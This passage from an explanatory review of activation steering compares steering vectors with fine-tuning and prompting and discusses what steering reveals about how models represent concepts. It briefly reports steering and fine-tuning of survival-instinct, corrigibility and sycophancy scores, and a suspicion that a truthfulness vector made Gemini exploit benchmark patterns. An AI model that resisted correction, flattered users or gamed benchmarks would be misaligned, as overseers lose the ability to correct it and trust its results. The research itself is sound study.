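| Myopic reward | 1.65 | 0.20 / 4.38 | 0.92 / 3.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.26 / 1.26 | 0.58 / 0.00 |

Fine-tuning moved the survival instinct score across almost the whole scale, while steering moved it by little more than a point. Fine-tuning also had more effect on corrigibility, and on coordination and refusal, which the table omits. Steering worked better for myopic reward and sycophancy, and only steering reduced hallucination. Fine-tuning toward sycophancy taught the model to pick the letter of the sycophantic answer, but its written answers became no more sycophantic.

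Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs, about four times the computation needed to make a vector. Both take little computation, but the comparison leaves out CAA's search for a layer. Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the learning rate or the length of training, and they say that steering would probably add less to a better-tuned baseline.

The sycophancy result had already been disputed online. In their first public write-up, the CAA researchers said that steering outperformed both fine-tuning and few-shot prompting (putting examples in the prompt). Critics replied that developers want less sycophancy, and that both steering and fine-tuning had reduced it to about zero. The test therefore could not show that steering was better, or that it added anything. One of the researchers answered that the prediction had been that the effects of the two methods would add up,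 not that steering would do better, and offered to try harder questions.

The few-shot prompts were easier to beat. Examples of non-sycophantic answers seemed to make the 13B model more sycophantic. A critic suggested that simply asking the model not to be sycophantic would have been a fairer comparison, and the researchers conceded that they should have chosen the prompts more carefully.

### AxBench

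Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *AXBENCH*. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. Each training method got up to 144 examples per concept. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the requests and tested the best one on the other half.

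| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | Trains all weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Subtracts average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a feature from a learned dictionary | 0.165 |

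Difference of means, the method in AxBench most similar to CAA, scored about a quarter as much as prompting. CAA might have scored somewhat higher, because its contrast pairs are identical except for the final letter, whereas the positive and negative texts in AxBench answered different requests. The same difference-of-means vectors were among the best methods in the study at detecting whether a passage contained a concept, slightly ahead of prompting a judge model, so their weak steering scores did not come from failing to find the concepts.

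### Broad traits and exact wording

Many AxBench concepts are narrow, which may have put steering at a disadvantage. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set targets at three levels of detail for personality, sentiment and language style. For example, the broad target might be enthusiasm, the middle one showing it through celebratory emphasis, and the most specific one using the word "hooray". They rated answers from 0 to 4, combining concept, relevance and fluency as AxBench does. These are the averages over the three areas for Gemma-2-9B. RePS trains the vector on preferred and rejected answers.

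| Target | Unsteered | Instruction in prompt | Difference of means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | 1.19 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Manner of expression | 1.18 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Exact wording | 0.07 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

For broad traits, steering worked as well as a plain instruction, and the best steering method also matched the instruction on the other two models, from the Llama and Qwen families. With three examples in the prompt, prompting was again clearly better on those two. For exact wording, the difference of means was almost useless, even with a higher coefficient. The demonstrations of ActAdd and CAA both used moods, topics and general dispositions, where steering is most likely to work.

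### Imitating a prompt

A prompt also works by changing activations, so researchers can record those changes and try to reproduce them. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and compared the activations. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and almost not at all at others, whereas CAA adds the same vector at every token.

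Their method learns how strongly to steer at each token from the activation *h* at that token:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) · *z*

The steering vector is *z*, and *α* is the usual overall coefficient. The weights *w* and the bias *b* determine how much of the vector this token receives, and the maximum with zero means that some tokens receive none. The researchers trained *z*, *w* and *b* so that the steered activations would match those produced by a successful prompt.

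When applied at every layer, the method beat prompting on the two parts of AxBench tested, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. On the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the request. Steering at a single layer scored lower than prompting in both cases. The method also beat prompting at producing evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas in three models, when compared at equal coherence.

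Varying the steering strength by token accounts for only part of the improvement. On the larger Gemma model, a constant vector trained in the same way and applied at every layer scored 1.053, compared with 0.322 for the untrained difference of means. Most of the gain on that model came from training and from steering at all layers, both of which lose some of the simplicity that made ActAdd and CAA attractive.

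### What a vector offers beyond a prompt

Steering has practical advantages even when a prompt scores equally well. The coefficient can take any value, so a developer can strengthen a behavior slightly or a great deal, which is hard to specify in words. A vector also uses none of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. And a user cannot turn it off by telling the model to ignore it, as sometimes happens with a system prompt, although Tan and colleagues' results show that opposing instructions can weaken its effect.

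The strongest case is for combining steering vectors with prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions that a program can check, such as dividing an answer into three sections. Used alone, their vectors did not consistently beat the written instruction. On Gemma-2-9B, the model followed the instruction 71.9% of the time with the best vector, compared with 85.7% with the prompt. Adding a single-layer version of the vectors to the prompt improved results on all four models.

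| Model | Followed instruction: prompt | Prompt and steering | Coherence: prompt | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The gain was smallest on Gemma-2-9B, the model that already followed the prompt best.

### The Gemini trial

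A team at Google DeepMind tried to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful with a steering vector trained on 256 questions from TruthfulQA. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy on other TruthfulQA questions by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions in the prompt as examples raised it by 4. A variant of the vector that left the model's other abilities mostly intact raised accuracy by about 11 points.

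After Google updated the model, the vector worked as well as before, reaching 92.6%, up from 75% without steering. But 256 examples in the prompt now reached 95%, and so did LoRA. Combining the vector with LoRA no longer helped, and steering made free-form answers slightly worse. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt now strongly preferred the system prompt, and the researchers ended the project.

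They also discovered that an apparent early improvement on a second test, HaluEval, came from a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. They concluded that the multiple-choice versions of both tests were low quality, and that the vector might have led the model to exploit patterns in TruthfulQA instead of making it more truthful.

### Whether newer models resist steering

The same team had found that CAA worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not carry over to Gemini 1.5, so they trained their vectors instead. The trained vector produced as large a gain on the updated Gemini 1.5 as on the original, which is evidence against the possibility that newer models are harder to steer in general.

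Results from open models show no clear trend either. In AxBench, the difference of means scored about 0.24 on both the 2B and the 9B model, while the score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven of the larger models they tried. Training a model to follow instructions made function vectors more effective on average and task vectors less effective. In these comparisons, steering fell further behind prompting mainly because prompting improved. But all of these models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may respond differently.

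## What steering shows about how models represent concepts

Turner and colleagues added a vector to GPT-2-XL's activations at a roughly chosen location, and the model produced text about weddings. A similar change to the memory of most programs would produce garbage. They explain the result with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If this is right, a steering vector works because it adds a concept in the form the model already uses.

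### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, each concept has its own vector, and the activations at any point are a weighted sum of these vectors:

*a* = *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + *x*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *d*₁ is the direction for the first concept and *x*₁ is how strongly that concept is present. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reduces the hypothesis to two rules. The first is that combining concepts adds their vectors. The second is that a concept has a longer vector when it is stronger or more certainly present. Suppose the direction for feedback is (1, 0) and for informality (0, 1). Slightly informal feedback might then be (3, 1), and very informal feedback (3, 4).

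Steering relies on both rules. The first implies that adding a vector should add a concept, and the second implies that the coefficient should control the concept's strength.

Olah considers these rules more important than the idea that every concept has exactly one direction. Engels and colleagues, for example, found that models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which takes at least two dimensions but can still obey both rules. Olah writes that if concepts in general broke these rules, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a model's weights.

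The hypothesis also has a weak form, that models represent some or many concepts as directions, and a strong form, that they represent all or nearly all concepts this way. Smith (2024) draws this distinction in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* and thinks the evidence for the weak form is good but the strong form is speculative, because finding many linear concepts reveals little about the rest. A chess-playing network might move its knights correctly using a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without any direction that represents the rule for how knights move.

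Successful steering can support only the weak form, one concept at a time. The behaviors that Tan and colleagues could not steer may be exceptions to the strong form. Braun similarly concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. But steering can also fail because the contrast pairs were bad, so a failure does not prove that no such direction exists.

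### The causal argument

Turner and colleagues' argument from steering to the hypothesis has three steps:

1. A linear probe can often detect a property of the text from the activations, which therefore contain that information in a form that is easy to read.
2. Adding the corresponding direction changes what the model writes. Later layers therefore use what lies along that direction.
3. The same direction works on many prompts, so its meaning is fairly stable.

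Probes can show that a network carries information about a concept, but not that it uses that information. The love vector is evidence that it does. So is a test of the wedding vector on 500 web documents, where the words whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings. "Bride" became about five times as likely. The tokens "OG" and "08" also became at least twice as likely, for no obvious reason. Turner and colleagues suggest that the directions for these tokens overlap with those for wedding words, which could happen if a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

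Turner and colleagues compared the anger vector with random vectors of the same size to test whether any large disturbance would have a similar effect. The random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but had little visible effect on the text. Raj's random-direction controls on newer models also suggest that steering doesn't work merely because the disturbance is large.

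The third step has less support. Turner and colleagues propose that a direction such as love versus hate stays about the same across a broad class of inputs, but they claim a causal effect only for the limited contexts they examined. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides better evidence. It tests function vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or plurals, with each task worded in eight ways. Vectors made from one wording usually worked almost as well on the others. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest loss in accuracy was about 18 percentage points, for translating English into Spanish. Steering toward broader dispositions backfired on some questions, which is evidence that the effect of a direction is much less stable for these dispositions.

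### Is a steering vector a hidden prompt?

Turner and colleagues argue that adding a wedding vector differs from inserting the word "weddings" into the text. A researcher can add three times the vector for "wedding" and subtract three times the vector for a space, all at one position. No typed prompt is equivalent to this, because a prompt either contains a word or doesn't.

The anger experiment described earlier was a test of this idea. Turner and colleagues added each vector at layer 20, and besides the two already mentioned they tried one recorded at layer 2:

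| Where they recorded the vector | Effect on the text |
|---|---|
| Layer 20 | Abusive |
| Layer 2 | Angrier, but switching between insults and compliments |
| Before any layer (the bare word embeddings) | Very small, if any |

Most of the vector's effect on tone therefore comes from what the first 20 layers compute from the words, not from the words' initial vectors. This rules out the simplest version of the hidden-prompt explanation, in which the initial vectors alone produce the effect. But those layers also process the words of a real prompt, so adding their result at layer 20 could still resemble including the word in the prompt.

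The experiment also has practical weaknesses. It relies on sample completions instead of measuring how often the model produces angry text, and the anger vector failed on the first LLaMA. The residual stream has a much smaller magnitude in the earliest layers, so the bare embeddings may have had little effect partly because they were too weak.

The wedding perplexity comparison is better evidence that steering differs from prompting, because prepending the word hurt predictions on unrelated text and adding the vector did not. But Heyman and Vandeputte got strong steering by training vectors to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes. Steering and prompting probably share some of their mechanism, even if a vector is not equivalent to any particular prompt.

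### Golden Gate Claude and refusal

ActAdd and CAA start from a chosen concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and then looked at which texts activated each feature. The strongest activations of one feature were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in other languages.

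The researchers then fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered unrelated questions, and it described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public try a version with the feature turned up, called *Golden Gate Claude*, for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

This connects the first two steps of the causal argument more closely than ActAdd does. Templeton and colleagues worked out what the feature meant from texts where it was active, then found that it had the matching effect in texts where it was not. But they had picked features that were easy to interpret, and ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range. Sparse autoencoder features also scored poorly in AxBench, so one vivid example does not show that they generally control models well.

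Refusal is another supporting case. Arditi and colleagues, cited by Nadaf, found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in several chat models.

### One vector for four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the two rules most directly. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. Which task the model performed depended only on the coefficient. If a vector's length always represented intensity, a larger coefficient would have produced more of the same behavior instead of a different one.

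In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. Their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task instead of combining the first two, as it should have under the addition rule.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt trained them to behave this way, so they may not correspond to anything the model represents on its own. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than averages do, with fewer side effects. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes these examples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

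The objection has some force. The 2019 work on vectors found by search showed that optimization can find a vector that makes a network reproduce random tokens, and nobody would call that vector a concept. Hewitt's experiments show what later layers can do with a specially designed input, which may be unlike anything they receive in normal use. The experiments also don't refute the weak form, and Hewitt agrees that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts.

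Hewitt's reply is strong for anyone using steering, though, because trained vectors often work best, and Hewitt's examples show that they can have an entirely different effect at an untested strength. Developers therefore can't assume that changing the coefficient will only weaken or strengthen the behavior they tested, or that two vectors tested separately will combine.

### Looking for the concept inside the vector

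If a steering vector contains the model's own representation of a concept, that representation should be detectable in the vector. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this with 950 concepts on the instruction-tuned 2B version of Gemma 2. Shukla made vectors with four methods at five layers and decomposed each into sparse autoencoder features. For every combination of method and layer, the expected feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

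Vectors computed without training seemed to align with some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. The vectors trained by gradient descent changed behavior the most, yet they were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

The test assumes that the autoencoder's features are the right ones to look for, which is uncertain. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature with their smallest autoencoder and eleven narrower ones with their largest. It is unclear which of these a San Francisco vector should contain. Even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue for studying individual neurons instead of learned features, after finding that a neuron added two unrelated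 concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Shukla's result may therefore reflect a problem with the vectors, the features, or both.

Nadaf's main experiment uses the logit lens instead of autoencoders. The logit lens takes activations from earlier layers and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores. Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens could not find the right answer in the unsteered model. But in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens failed at every layer. The opposite pattern appeared in only three. A small nonlinear network could read the answer in five of the 10 cases, but none of the methods Nadaf tried could read it in the other five.

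The logit lens is only one kind of linear readout, and a linear probe trained for the task might do better. The logit lens is also used to detect the answer, while the steering vector may encode the instruction. A vector meaning "give the opposite" does not need to contain the word "cold", and an unsteered model that has not been told to give opposites may never compute that word. Nadaf favors this interpretation because even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy produced incoherent lists of words under the logit lens. The result shows that the directions that steer a model can differ from those that reveal its answer, but for these reasons it does not refute the linear representation hypothesis.

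### Many vectors for one behavior

Different vectors can also have the same effect. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first entry of a two-entry stream. The steering vector (2, 0) from the worked example and the vector (2, 7) would then produce identical text, and no test of the output could show which one, if either, matched the model's own representation.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put this in general terms. For weak steering, the change in the output scores is approximately *c* · *J* · *v*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes at the steering layer. If *J* · *u* = 0 for some other vector *u*, then

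*J* · (*v* + *u*) = *J* · *v*

so adding *u* to the steering vector makes no difference. The argument is sound where such a *u* exists and the approximation holds. But *J* varies with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

Their experiments on a Llama and a Qwen model are less convincing. Adding random vectors at right angles to the steering vector barely changed its effect on traits such as formality and politeness, but those random vectors had a length of only 1, which may be small compared with the steering vector. They also found that two methods of making a vector gave very different directions with similar effects. But they judged this by comparing the two steered outputs with each other, so two vectors that both did very little would also appear to have similar effects.

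Two other pieces of evidence support the same conclusion without depending on this setup. One is Braun's vectors from different prompt styles. The other, which Nadaf cites, is work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all caused the same behavior. At most a few of these could be the direction the model normally uses.

A successful steering experiment shows that a direction has a causal effect on the output, but not that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept. To establish this, a researcher would also need to show that the direction is active when the model processes the concept without steering, as Templeton and colleagues did for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the model relies on the direction in those cases.

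Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models as the models answered questionnaires about risk and performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behavior in the tasks, so a vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may do little to make its decisions more cautious. This matters when a developer names a vector after the behavior it seems to control.
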